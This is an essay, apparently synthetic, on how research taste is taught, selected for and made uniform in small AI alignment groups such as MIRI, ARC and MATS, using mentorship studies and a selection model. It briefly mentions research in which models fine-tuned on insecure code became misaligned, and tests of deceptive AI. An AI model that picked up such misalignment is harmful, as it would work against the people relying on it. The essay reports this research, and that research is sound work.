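# How research taste is passed on, selected for and made uniform in small AI alignment groups

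## What are research taste and a research school?

Research taste is a researcher's judgement about which problems, methods and results are worth pursuing, often formed before they can fully explain it. The phrase is common among people who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. The *Research Taste* page on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment work first appears, defines taste as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive questions.

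Much of that work happens in small groups. A few senior people train the newcomers, choose who joins and decide which ideas get time, so the whole group can end up sharing their taste. This is awkward in alignment, because for many questions nobody finds out for years whether that taste was good.

### Narrow and broad senses of taste

Some people use "research taste" only for picking problems. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah, who works at the AI company Anthropic, uses it to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. In a later interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he broadened the meaning slightly to include good ways of attacking a problem, and distinguished taste from technique. A chemist's skill with pipettes and a programmer's fluency with a code editor are both technique.

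Neel Nanda, who like Olah studies what goes on inside neural networks, uses the term much more broadly. Nanda applies it to every key decision in a project where there is no obvious way to find the right answer, from choosing the problem to judging which odd results deserve a closer look. In this view, taste draws on explicit theories about the subject, a picture of what the field most needs to know and a degree of conviction, as well as gut feeling. Nanda warns that conviction tends to come well before the accuracy that would justify it.

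Research taste, in the narrow sense, is whatever leads a researcher to choose one project over another. For example, a doctoral student might have six months and two possible projects on flattery in chatbots. One would measure how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. The other would look for what changes inside the model when it does so. The first project will almost certainly produce a number, though probably one much like those already published, while the second may find nothing.

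Suppose the student picks the search, and in week three notices that the model gives way far more often on history than on arithmetic. The difference could be a clue or an accident of wording. Somebody has to decide whether to chase it, which experiment would tell which it is, and when to give up. Nanda would call these decisions taste too. This broad sense is more useful for thinking about groups, since colleagues can agree on which problem matters and still disagree about what would count as a result.

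Much of taste is tacit knowledge, which people show in practice but cannot fully put into words. In *Two rules for good research taste*, Garriga-Alonso describes taste as reflexive excitement or scepticism, in extreme cases with a racing heart or a clenched throat, and says that nobody can pass it on effectively without direct experience. But the essay also gives some rules, such as distrusting any direction that needs a lot of mathematics and has much promise but no impressive results, so at least part of taste can be put into words.

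The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who named tacit knowledge in the 1950s, thought that apprentices pick it up by watching and copying a master. *A Toolkit for Travelling Facts* asks how copying can pass on knowledge that nobody can turn into instructions, given that an observer could describe or draw the gestures an apprentice copies. Polanyi's answer is that the apprentice also absorbs rules the master does not know about. If he is right, the apprentice cannot easily separate the master's wisdom from the master's habits, because neither of them can state the rules being passed on.

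### Schools and invisible colleges

A research school, as the historian Gerald Geison defined it, is a small group of "mature scientists" who work side by side with their advanced students on a reasonably coherent research programme. They share an institution and are in direct, continuous contact. Servos (1993), in *Research Schools and Their Histories*, already treats this definition as canonical. The standard example is Justus Liebig's chemistry laboratory at Giessen in the 1840s. A school needs patrons, a steady intake of students and a leader who can direct them to productive problems. It also needs a stock of problems that students can finish in limited time by predictable methods, which parts of alignment research conspicuously lack.

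An invisible college is looser than a research school. *The intellectual structure and substance of the knowledge utilization field* describes it as a group of elite scientists who live far apart but exchange information to keep up with their field. Derek de Solla Price, the historian who popularized the term in the 1960s, estimated that a scientist can follow the work of perhaps a hundred others, and thought these groups form as a result. Danús, Dinneen and colleagues (2026), in *Informal connections outweigh coauthorship ties in academic impact*, reconstructed such informal ties from the acknowledgments in journal articles and found that publications by scholars outside this network had less impact.

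The difference matters for taste because a school involves more contact. A member of an invisible college reads colleagues' drafts and meets them at conferences. A student in a school hears the leader's opinion of half-finished work week after week, including work that is never published, and usually depends on that leader for a place. Price suggested that invisible colleges had already replaced the older model of a professor surrounded by graduate students. According to Servos, later historians found instead that rival schools competed within the colleges. A field with more than one school can therefore stay varied even if each school is uniform.

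The sociologist Diana Crane used the word "school" only for closed groups, like religious sects, whose disciples accept a leader's ideas uncritically and which quickly expel anyone who deviates. Geison's more neutral definition covers both open and closed groups, so one has to examine a school to find out which it is.

### Alignment research and its missing feedback

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Empirical alignment research tests alignment questions with experiments on AI models. In one example Carlsmith gives, researchers trained language models further on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Carlsmith considers this kind of work unusually well placed, even compared with biology or physics, because researchers can look inside the models they study and run experiments at computer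 speed.

Conceptual alignment research uses mainly argument and mathematics to work out what the alignment problem is and what could solve it. It includes attempts to define precisely what an agent is, and proposals for supervising AI systems that do not exist yet. Researchers evaluate this work mainly by thinking and arguing about it, and no later result settles whether they were right. When the work includes a theorem about ideal reasoners, a referee can check that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but the proof does not show whether those assumptions capture the danger that prompted the work.

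In the LessWrong comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one commenter objected to the distinction between the two kinds of research, arguing that ordinary science is full of conceptual work. The commenter had found two published figures for how fast the brain reabsorbs certain signalling chemicals, about one millisecond and about ten, and suspected that one set of experimenters was not measuring what it thought it was. More measurements alone would not have produced that suspicion. Carlsmith replied that the distinction concerns how an idea is evaluated, not the kind of thinking behind it. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but physicists could test it, so it does not count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense.

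That seems a fair but partial answer, and the commenter's follow-up is harder to answer. An author can usually check a reviewer's claim that a paper lacks some key idea, but has no way to check a claim that nothing is missing. The commenter had AI reviewers in mind, but the same applies when a room full of colleagues all think a paper is fine.

This is why taste matters more where feedback is slow or absent. Even in empirical work, as Olah points out, it often takes months to find out whether an idea was good, so a researcher gets feedback on only a few ideas a year. Olah's exercises are mostly ways to get feedback faster, such as asking a mentor to rate ideas. Empirical researchers do eventually find out, but in conceptual work, researchers often use the same judgement to choose a problem and to assess the answer, so mistaken taste can go undetected. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026)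 note in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that many of the tasks involved in reducing AI risk are of this kind, with no practical way to verify an answer.

Carlsmith observes that, as models have improved, researchers have become able to test some ideas about deceptive AI that began as pure theory. A bad choice of direction wastes a lot of effort in both theoretical and empirical work. Partly for that reason, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduced a test of judgement about empirical safety proposals. Even on these proposals, the researchers' first preferences matched only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

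Five organizations sit at different points on this map:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, spent much of its history on mathematical theories of how an ideal agent would reason.
- The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, does theoretical work on problems such as getting an AI model to report what it knows.
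- Anthropic's interpretability team takes up the question Olah poses in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, namely what these systems are actually computing.
- MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, places newcomers with established mentors for a few months at a time.
- Refine was a short incubator that the company Conjecture ran in 2022 for people with unusual conceptual approaches to alignment.

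A research agenda is a connected set of problems with a view of why solving them would help. Each group has its own, except MATS, which has a collection of its mentors' agendas. Not all of the groups are schools in Geison's full sense. MATS scholars work closely with a mentor but soon scatter, and Refine hardly lasted long enough to count. Historians have also had trouble deciding which groups count as research schools, but Servos does not think this invalidates the category.

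### Three ways a group comes to think alike

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of problems, methods or assumptions within a group, whatever its cause. At least three things can cause it in a small research group.

Teaching is the obvious one. Students arrive with few opinions or different ones and come to share their mentor's.

People are selected before they are taught anything. A taste filter is any decision, whether on admission, hiring, funding or review, that favours people or ideas because they fit the judge's research taste. Applicants also filter themselves by applying where they expect to like the work. Another LessWrong commenter thought that fields without decisive evidence are especially vulnerable to taste filters. The commenter argued that biologists who are right can keep gathering data until the others give in, but that bad ideas survive in philosophy because nobody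 can prove them wrong, so the people who hold them advance and hire others like themselves. This argument draws on general experience rather than data, but the mechanism is plausible and could operate without anyone acting in bad faith.

Some people join a group and still disagree with it. Olah describes doctoral students who twist their interests into something an adviser will accept, and who end up with ideas shaped by compromise. Olah advises either adopting the group's interests for a while or moving somewhere more congenial, and generally favours moving. An outsider who visits later sees a harmonious group whether the people who disagreed have left or have stayed and conformed.

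We can learn little from agreement within a laboratory. Suppose one in five young researchers favours a certain approach, and four laboratories each end up with ten members who all endorse it.

| How the laboratory recruited | What happened next | Where the other views went |
|---|---|---|
| Hired ten people who already favoured the approach | Nothing | They never came in |
| Hired ten at random, two of them in favour | The seniors persuaded the other eight | They are gone |
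| Hired ten at random, two of them in favour | The other eight kept their doubts to themselves | They are still there, unspoken |
| Hired fifty at random, ten of them in favour | The other forty left over the years | They are in other laboratories |

A survey of current members would give the same result in all four laboratories, but the remedies would differ a good deal. An anonymous questionnaire might restore variety in a laboratory where members kept their doubts to themselves, though it would be useless in one that had hired only people who already agreed.

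Statisticians know this as a general problem. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that without strong assumptions, observation cannot in general separate homophily (the tendency of similar people to form ties), social influence, and the direct effect of people's traits on what they do. Simple imitation can create a false link between traits and choices. If mathematicians mostly talk to and copy one another, an approach that caught on among them by accident will look like one that suits how mathematicians think.

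Shared surroundings make it even harder to tell why a group's members agree. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) lists them, along with homophily, as a nearly universal difficulty, because people with ties to one another also tend to meet the same outside influences. Members of an alignment group may read the same papers and depend on the same funder. They may also have seen the same good evidence. Garriga-Alonso argues that repeated contact with reality makes tastes converge. If so, some agreement is a result of learning. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what members believed before they arrived, and something about the people the group rejected or lost.

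### Speed or blind spots

The worry about like-minded groups is much older than AI. August Kekulé, a nineteenth-century chemist who began as Liebig's pupil and then learned from three other masters, told people to free themselves from the spirit of the school if they wanted to do something of their own. The historian John Theodore Merz, writing around 1900, was more impressed by how members of a school finished what the master had begun and carried the ideas into outlying fields. Servos, who reports both views, mostly agrees with more recent historians that schooling and originality need not conflict, because eminent scientists often come out of the laboratories of other eminent scientists. But selection alone could produce that pattern, if the most promising students go to the most famous laboratories.

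For alignment, the question is whether strong filtering on taste speeds up early conceptual progress or locks in blind spots. A blind spot is a promising question or a serious error that a group overlooks because its members share the same assumptions. The case for speed is that a small group with a common taste doesn't have to reargue its foundations every week and can drop weak ideas before spending a year on them. The case against is that the same filter removes the people most likely to notice when the foundations are wrong. In an experimental science, the results would eventually expose the error, but in conceptual work there may be nobody else to catch it, so a group could move quickly for years without noticing its blind spot.

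## How does taste pass from mentor to student?

Students can learn from a mentor how to recognize good problems, and a group full of students with this skill will probably move faster. But students who learn only to like what the mentor likes also pick up the mentor's mistakes. It is hard to tell the two kinds of student apart, at least until someone finds out whether the mentor was right.

The evidence comes mainly from what eminent scientists remember about their training and from databases that link tens of thousands of scientists to their advisers. Both show fairly clearly that successful mentors tend to have successful students, but much less clearly why.

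### What Nobel laureates remember learning

For *Scientific Elite*, the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman followed the careers of all the American Nobel laureates from 1907 to 1972 and interviewed 41 of the 56 then living in the United States. Robert Merton had already used her interviews in his 1968 essay *The Matthew Effect in Science* to examine what the laureates gained from their own teachers. Merton thought they gained techniques and information, but that the norms and values that govern significant research mattered more. Almost all the laureates stressed finding problems as well as solving them. They said a sense of taste in seizing on fundamental problems mattered most in their work, and they typically traced it to their years of training.

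One laureate had worked for a leading chemist who pushed students to look for important things instead of endless detail or small gains in accuracy. Another learned in a European laboratory that an unimportant experiment is just as hard to do as an important one, and often harder. Anyone can write that lesson down, as Merton did, but working in the laboratory seems to have given the laureate a reason to believe it.

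Masters also taught restraint. The biologist Seymour Benzer recalled that Max Delbrück, a founder of molecular biology, wrote to Benzer's wife asking her to tell Benzer to stop writing so many papers. Benzer stopped, and felt that Delbrück had saved him from going "down the biochemical drain". The laureates were also willing to do pedestrian work for a while, because they trusted themselves to recognize the next big problem. Merton thought they had learned this patience partly by watching their masters succeed after long delays, which taught it better than a lecture could have.

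Of 55 American laureates, 34 had worked when young under a total of 46 other laureates. This figure comes from looking only at winners. Laureates must have had many students who never won anything, and those students might remember the same lessons. Future laureates were also concentrated in a few universities. According to Merton, six universities awarded 22% of American doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of the doctorates that went to future laureates. One reader of *Teaching the Unteachable*, a LessWrong post on this subject, suspected that in 1930 most physics students at top universities had a laureate for a teacher anyway. Another pointed out that students had to compete for these apprenticeships, and that those who got them gained political advantages as well as skills.

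Zuckerman described a process of "bilateral associative selection", in which masters look for promising apprentices while ambitious apprentices look for promising masters. *Social stratification in science*, by Bukodi, Goldthorpe and Steinberg, asks whether this account applies outside the United States. If it does, some of the taste that laureates remember acquiring may be what led them to the right laboratory, since a student who can tell which professor is doing the most interesting work already has a fair amount of taste.

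### What does "tacit knowledge" explain?

Polanyi's idea that apprentices absorb rules their masters cannot state would account for much of what the laureates described. The best-known evidence for it is *The TEA Set* (Harry Collins, 1974), a study of how laboratories copied a new kind of gas laser that a North American group had designed. Other groups failed to make the laser work even when they had specific written instructions. They succeeded only after somebody had visited the original laboratory or come from it, or after very close discussion with the people there. The designers did not know exactly which of the things they did made the laser work, so they could not put them in the instructions.

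A laser makes this easy to study because it either produces a beam or doesn't, so the visitors knew at once whether they had brought the right knowledge home. A student who spends four years with a mentor learning to choose problems has no such test of whether they have learned it.

Contact with a mentor can also give students confidence. Collins (2001) returned to tacit knowledge in a study of experimental physicists and their measurements. One physicist said that getting a helium-neon laser started took so much patience that nobody would believe it could work without having been told. In the physicist's words, "Once you know it will go you can do it." Merton's laureates seem to have got similar evidence from their masters that a person could aim very high and still cope. Such confidence is useful when a problem has a solution, but a mentor can give students just as much confidence in a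 problem that has none. In alignment research, nobody yet knows which of the big problems can be solved.

Some historians think that "tacit knowledge" is often an excuse for not explaining anything. Servos credits the historian Kathryn Olesko with this challenge and largely accepts it. Saying that certain laboratories produce so many creative scientists because they pass on tacit knowledge explains little unless we can say what that knowledge is. If it is just "whatever the students of those laboratories have", the explanation is circular. Servos warns that talk of tacit knowledge can hide precisely what historians need to find out, and that until they do, claims about the importance of research schools are not fully supported.

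Servos suggests that technique is only a small part of what masters teach. The larger part is guidance on the "problem-structure" of a field, along with the enthusiasm and inspiration to keep going. Problem-structure here means roughly where to look for questions, how to phrase them and how much time each deserves. The doctoral student who was choosing between two projects on flattery in chatbots lacked ordinary information of this kind. A good mentor might say that three groups have already measured the effect, that looking for its cause inside the model depends on a method that often gives false positives, and that somebody should therefore test the method first.

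Servos offers this as a suggestion, without evidence of how large each part is. But if most of what students learn is a map, someone can write it down. Servos thinks an exceptional textbook can sometimes substitute for personal contact, and mentions James Watson's *Molecular Biology of the Gene* and Richard Feynman's *Lectures on Physics*, while noting that few scientists can write like that. People outside the group can also read a written map and object to it. A group that teaches its map only in conversation never hears those objections, which seems a stronger reason to worry about tacit teaching than doubts about whether it works.

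### Exercises for learning taste

Olah and Nanda both treat taste as something people can practise. Nanda compares a new researcher's intuition to an untrained neural network. It starts out bad and improves with data, but research provides very little. In this comparison, a mentor provides labelled examples, so the student learns much faster than by trial and error while researching alone. Nanda therefore tells students to predict their mentor's answer before asking. When the answer surprises them, Nanda advises them to find out what the mentor knew that they didn't, and to repeat the reasoning in their own words to check that they understood it.

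Nanda also recommends exercises that need no mentor. Students can predict an experiment's result in writing and review the prediction afterwards, or guess a paper's methods and results before reading them, though papers are a biased sample because failures seldom get published. Students get better at choosing the next experiment fairly quickly, because feedback often arrives within days. Learning to choose projects takes much longer, and Nanda advises newcomers not to blame themselves for that.

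In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah asks the reader to list research ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ratings that still seem wrong after reflection. In another exercise, the reader waits for other people to try an idea the reader once had, then compares the results with what they expected. Seeing someone else publish the idea can be painful, but the reader gets feedback without doing the project. Olah also suggests interviewing researchers about how they pick problems, and reading the history of science to see why some people pursued directions that their contemporaries ignored.

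These exercises train different skills. A student learns to predict the mentor's judgment when the mentor rates ideas, and to predict results by watching how ideas turn out. The difference is small if the mentor has excellent taste, but it is not zero. Suppose a mentor can tell good ideas from bad ones 70% of the time. A student who starts by guessing and learns to predict the mentor perfectly improves from 50% to 70%, but also copies all the mentor's mistakes. Both are then wrong about the same 30 ideas in 100, and neither can correct the other. If the student instead reached 70% by watching results, and made mistakes unrelated to the mentor's, both would be wrong about only 9 ideas in 100.

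Real mistakes would overlap more than that, since mentor and student read the same papers. Learning from results is also much slower, because a researcher may see the outcome of only a few ideas in a year, while a mentor can rate fifty in an afternoon. A beginner is probably better off copying a good mentor. Copying becomes less useful as the student catches up, because the student has less left to gain and still shares the mentor's mistakes.

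Olah sees this risk. One exercise asks readers how their own taste and their community's have been wrong over the past few years, and whether a neighbouring school with different taste might have a point. Some people who replied to Olah went further. Christian Szegedy, a machine-learning researcher, said that most of the errors in his research came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas that everyone called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov advised graduate students not to listen to their advisers at all, though he admitted that this advice could be used to overturn itself. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's view but warned of survivorship bias, because we seldom hear from people who ignored their mentors and wasted three years. Olah also suspected that many doctoral students would find it very hard to set their own agenda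 from the start.

In conceptual alignment research, students mostly can't do the exercises that depend on results. If someone else tries a student's idea for a definition of agency, they produce an essay, and the student learns whether people liked it. The mentor's rating is then nearly all the feedback the student gets, and the mentor probably learned the same way from somebody else. Students can still check proofs, look for counterexamples and argue with people from other groups. This catches plenty of bad reasoning but helps less in judging whether a problem was worth choosing.

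### Do students of better mentors do better?

A fair test would randomly assign equally able students to mentors and wait thirty years, but nobody is going to run one. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, came about as close as existing records allow by linking doctoral records to publications for 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017.

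Good students seek out good mentors, so a plain comparison between mentors would mostly measure who attracted the best students. Ma and colleagues therefore put together groups of mentors who looked nearly the same on 11 attributes:

- discipline, gender, year of first publication and university rank
- number of publications, citations, average journal impact and h-index (a combined measure of output and citations)
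- number of students, number of co-authors and area of expertise

One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Ma and colleagues reasoned that this mentor already had a hidden ability to do prizewinning work, and that students who graduated before the prize could learn from that ability without having been drawn by the mentor's fame. They compared those students with the students of the matched mentors.

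| What the student achieved | Raw ratio of probabilities | Odds ratio after regression |
|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Joined the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Did both and ranked in the top 25% of the field by citations | 5.4 | 1.5 |

The raw column is the success rate of one set of students divided by that of the other. The last column comes from a regression that also accounts for factors such as the student's citations and co-authors, the mentor's number of students, and how much their topics differed. For prizes, the regression coefficient is 0.732, and *e* to the power of 0.732 is about 2.1, so having a future prizewinner as mentor roughly doubles the odds.

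Neither column measures the effect of mentoring alone. The raw ratios include any advantage the students brought with them. The regression removes some of that advantage, but it may also remove part of the mentor's effect. If a mentor teaches a student to choose better problems and the student's citations rise as a result, comparing only students with similar citations hides some of the benefit. This could make the adjusted figures too low, while unmeasured talent could make them too high.

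Ma and colleagues looked for differences in talent between the two sets of students. Their first jobs were at universities of almost identical rank, and a sample of IQ scores showed no significant difference. For about ten years after graduation, the students of future prizewinners published less than the others and averaged fewer citations a year (28 against 37), but after that they moved ahead.

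This delay fits Merton's picture of laureates who learned to wait for important problems. Ma and colleagues argue that it makes their comparison conservative, since an early lead in science usually grows. It could also mean that the two sets of students differed from the start in something that job rankings and IQ tests miss. Future prizewinners may attract unusually patient or ambitious students, perhaps because those students can see how good the work is before the prize is awarded. Either way, anyone who had judged these mentors by their students' first five years of work would have picked the wrong ones.

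Samuel Way, Aaron Clauset and others paired computer scientists who had trained at similarly prestigious universities and published similar numbers of papers, but then got jobs at universities of different standing. Their careers diverged after they were hired, according to Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* Training helped people get the job, but among colleagues at the same university, the researchers found no statistical difference in productivity between those who had trained at more and less prestigious places. The study measured productivity rather than taste, and departmental prestige rather than mentoring, but it suggests that a later workplace can account for advantages that people usually credit to training.

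Clauset told Undark that no matched-pair study, including this one, can control for things missing from the data, such as charisma or stronger letters of recommendation. Clauset also suggested that some professors may be famous because they had great students, rather than the other way around.

Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They counted how many doctoral students each went on to train, which tends to go with other signs of academic success. Among mentors who eventually trained ten or more students, students from the first third of the mentor's career went on to train 29% more students than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer. A mentor's taste alone cannot easily explain this difference.

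Malmgren and colleagues suggest that these mentors may have given each student less time as their careers went on, or that ambitious students may have preferred mentors who were still rising. The researchers could not tell from their data whether teaching or selection was responsible. They also found that students of mentors with fewer than three students went on to train 37% more students than expected. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found in their regressions that students did worse when their mentor had many others. If taste passes through long hours of talk about half-finished work, a mentor with a dozen students may not have enough time to pass it on.

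### Should students stay close to their mentors?

Ma and colleagues also found that students did better when they worked on topics different from the mentor's and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. But they cite an older survey in which 62 highly productive mentors overwhelmingly named as their most successful students those whose careers were essentially identical to their own. Mentors who judge students this way could easily steer them towards imitation while sincerely trying to help.

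Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, asked whether students can go too far from their mentors. They analysed over 500,000 mentor–student pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, with some 10 million papers. For each pair they drew a network in which two papers are linked if some later paper cites both. They then measured topic divergence, how far a student's research topics depart from those of the mentor, as the average distance between the student's papers and the mentor's:

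$$L = \frac{1}{|E|\,|R|}\sum_{e \in E,\; r \in R} d(e,r)$$

Here *E* is the set of the student's papers, *R* is the set of the mentor's, and *d*(*e*, *r*) is the fewest links between the two papers. *L* is small if the two researchers' papers usually appear in the same reference lists.

In all three fields, students' citations rose with this distance up to a point and then fell, so students who diverged moderately were cited most. This need not contradict Ma and colleagues, who fitted only a straight line. If most students stay fairly close to their mentors, most of the data lie on the rising side of the curve, and a straight line through them will slope upwards.

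Xing and colleagues noticed that the structure of the citation network can distort distances measured through citations. A rarely cited paper may also look distant just because it was unsuccessful, since it has few links, and that alone could help bend the curve down at the far end. Xing and colleagues repeated the analysis using the meaning of titles and abstracts instead, and the inverted U remained, so it is probably not just a product of the citation measure.

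The most successful students often began with their mentor's side interests. Xing and colleagues called a topic primary if the mentor had published more on it than on their median topic, and secondary otherwise. In chemistry, about 37% of students overtook their mentor's citation impact in the secondary topics but not in the primary ones, while only 1% did the reverse. Part of this difference arises because mentors have usually published less on secondary topics, so their impact there is easier to exceed. But students who ended up with more impact than their mentors also moved into secondary topics early and then opened new ones. That seems a sensible strategy, because the mentor knows enough about a side interest to give useful advice and has less of a stake in being right about it.

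Ding, Liu and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*. They followed 11,289 new biomedical faculty members in the United States through their first ten years of independent work. Those whose research overlapped more with their adviser's won more grants from the National Institutes of Health, published more and received more citations. Their early papers were no less disruptive, meaning no less likely to turn a field in a new direction. Ding and colleagues tested several explanations and favoured the transfer of tacit knowledge over the benefit of the adviser's reputation.

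Differences in time scale may explain much of the disagreement. Ding and colleagues looked at the first decade, when the students of future prizewinners were behind in Ma and colleagues' data. Xing and colleagues limited their main analysis to people with careers of at least thirty years. Staying close to an adviser may help early and hurt later. The samples also leave out different people. Ding and colleagues studied only people who had already become professors, and Xing and colleagues could not count students who tried to be independent early and then left science. If bold choices drive many people out, a study of those who stayed will make boldness look safer than it is.

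Some students have two mentors and can combine what each teaches. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 life scientists, mostly in neuroscience, who had trained under a doctoral adviser and then a postdoctoral one. They compared the wording of trainees' and mentors' abstracts, leaving out papers that a trainee and mentor wrote together. As a sign that a trainee had stayed in research, they checked whether that person later trained anyone, and 60% never did.

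Trainees were more likely to stay if their two mentors did dissimilar work and their own work resembled that of both. Stephen David, a co-author, suggested to Undark that someone who combines two areas can claim one that nobody has explored. The finding is probably the most encouraging one for anyone worried about uniformity, since it suggests that a student can learn deeply from mentors without becoming a copy of either.

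The evidence for true synthesis is thinner than the simple comparisons suggest. In the full statistical model, resemblance to the postdoctoral mentor still helped, but resemblance to the doctoral adviser added nothing useful. Liénard and colleagues tested for two forms of selection, a move to a more prolific mentor and a move to a more thriving field, and found no significant effect of either. They could not test whether the kind of person who seeks out an unfamiliar laboratory would have done well anyway.

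Students whose supervisors have different expertise also risk falling between two fields. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) looked at over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and nearby parts of physics and chemistry, and measured success by the number of doctoral students each later supervised. Scientists who had several supervisors did better than those who had one. Having supervisors with different expertise raised both the chance of supervising many students and the chance of supervising none. Such a mix is risky for the student, but it might still benefit the field, where an original idea can make up for a few failed careers.

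### Leaving the topic and keeping the taste

All these studies measure success by prizes, grants, citations and jobs, which depend on the taste of the scientists who award them. Merton's essay is mostly about how unevenly scientists give credit. The laureates said that famous people get too much of it, and one recalled that a junior colleague who goes on to do good work often gains acceptance from having once worked with someone well known. Merton also describes a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that received a paper by Lord Rayleigh without his name on it. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merits in it after learning who had written it.

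Ma and colleagues partly dealt with this by looking separately at students who had graduated at least ten years before the mentor's prize. Those students were still 5.7 times as likely to win prizes, so the prestige of the mentor's new award cannot fully explain the effect. But this comparison can't rule out that a field's leading figures share a mistaken idea of what good work looks like. They would then give prizes to people who do that kind of work, whose students would learn to do it and win prizes as well, and in the data this would look like superb mentoring. Experiments limit how long this can go on in chemistry or physics, but not in a field whose members judge ideas mainly by discussion. These findings are therefore weaker evidence about conceptual alignment research than their sample sizes suggest.

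The findings on independence have a different weakness, because they are based on topics rather than taste. A physicist might value small models with exact solutions and distrust big simulations. If a student left the physicist's work on magnets to study bird flocks, but still used a small model with an exact solution, Xing and colleagues would record a large divergence even though the student had kept the mentor's taste entirely. Another student who stayed with magnets but ran enormous simulations would look like a follower.

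To explain their results, Ma and colleagues propose that students acquire versatile skills, such as choosing problems and framing questions, and then apply them to new topics. If so, the students who seem most independent may have absorbed the most of their mentor's judgement. Likewise, the members of an alignment group could work on five different topics and still share every assumption about what counts as progress.

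A more direct test would not be very hard to run. A mentor and a new student would separately rank the same thirty unfamiliar research proposals, then rank a fresh set a year later. Students of other mentors would rank them too, to show how much judgement changes with experience alone. Other people would then carry out some of the proposals. If the student's rankings had moved towards the mentor's but were no better at predicting results, the student would have learned the mentor's preferences. If they predicted results better, the student would have learned something about the subject, whether or not the two agreed more. Ma and colleagues ask for work that measures the components of tacit knowledge directly, and this test would be one way to begin.

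## How do groups filter people and ideas by taste, and what does it cost?

If a group takes ten out of a hundred applicants, its choice of people may do more to give members a common outlook than anything they learn afterwards. In MATS, for instance, mentors pick their own scholars. Senior researchers also filter ideas when they decide which proposals get money and time.

### A model of a taste filter

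Suppose a judge scores each candidate with the formula

$$S = w\,a + \sqrt{1-w^2}\;c$$

Here *a* is how close the candidate's taste is to the judge's, *c* is the candidate's competence, and *w* is the weight the judge gives to closeness. Both *a* and *c* follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent, so how close a candidate's taste is to the judge's doesn't predict their competence. The square root keeps the spread of the scores the same for any *w*. With *w* = 0.6, the score is 0.6*a* + 0.8*c*, so competence counts for more than closeness of taste.

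The judge admits the top 10%, whose scores average about 1.75 on this bell curve. These people average 0.6 × 1.75, or 1.05, on closeness and 0.8 × 1.75, or 1.40, on competence. A judge who ignored taste would have admitted people averaging 1.75 on competence. The preference for like-minded people therefore reduces the competence the group gains from being selective by a fifth.

The filter affects individual candidates much more. Someone whose taste is one standard deviation closer to the judge's than average needs a competence of at least 0.85 to get in, which about one in five applicants has, while someone one standard deviation further away needs at least 2.35, which about one in a hundred has.

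The variance of closeness within the group falls from 1 to about 0.70, so the filter moves the group's taste towards the judge's more than it narrows the range of taste within the group. About one in ten of those admitted still has taste further from the judge's than the average applicant's is. These members are all very competent, because they could not have got in otherwise. The group could sincerely point to them as evidence that it welcomes people who disagree.

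The filter costs nothing if closeness itself predicts good work to the degree the judge assumes. Let *r* be the weight that closeness really deserves, so that the quality of a candidate's later work is *ra* + √(1−*r*²)*c*. The people admitted then have an average quality of

$$1.75\left(r\,w + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{1-w^2}\right)$$

which is highest when *w* equals *r*. The table compares our judge, who uses *w* = 0.6, with one who ignores taste.

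| Weight closeness deserves (*r*) | Average quality with the taste filter | Average quality when selecting on competence alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.75 | 1.40 |
| 0.3 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 1.40 | 1.75 |
| −0.3 | 1.02 | 1.67 |

The two methods perform equally well when *r* is about 0.32. Judges can overrate their own taste by almost a factor of two and still do no worse than if they had ignored it. This seems a decent argument for letting good researchers trust their taste. But if their taste points even mildly in the wrong direction, as in the last row, the group does far worse than it would by ignoring taste.

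Conceptual alignment researchers mostly don't know *r*, and because they judge finished work by the same taste, they would probably estimate it too high.

The model values each person's work separately, so it gives no credit to a member who notices a mistake that everyone else has missed. Even a filter with the ideal weight could therefore leave a group with a blind spot. The model also assumes that the judge can see competence perfectly, but real judges seem to have trouble telling the strongest candidates apart. *Past performance, peer review, and project selection* (Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff, 2009) examined grants from the Dutch research council for the economic and social sciences. The council separated applicants with above-average publication and citation records from those with below-average ones. Within the better group, though, past performance did not correlate with getting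 a grant.

The council's choices may have reflected the proposals themselves, or luck. But when a judge cannot tell which of twenty strong candidates are strongest, even a slight preference for familiar thinking can decide who gets in.

### Cronyism and cognitive particularism

The sociologists Travis and Collins (the Collins who studied the lasers) observed grant committees at Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council. In 1991 they argued that cronyism, the bias people usually have in mind when they complain about committees, would have little effect on the overall direction of science. They were more concerned about "cognitive particularism", a preference for work that fits the reviewer's own school of thought.

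Only favoritism toward one's own school of thought is a taste filter. Reviewers from one school can push a whole field in one direction, even if they have never met the applicants. A committee of old friends may give a grant to the wrong physicist, but if the friends disagree about physics, the money still supports several kinds of physics.

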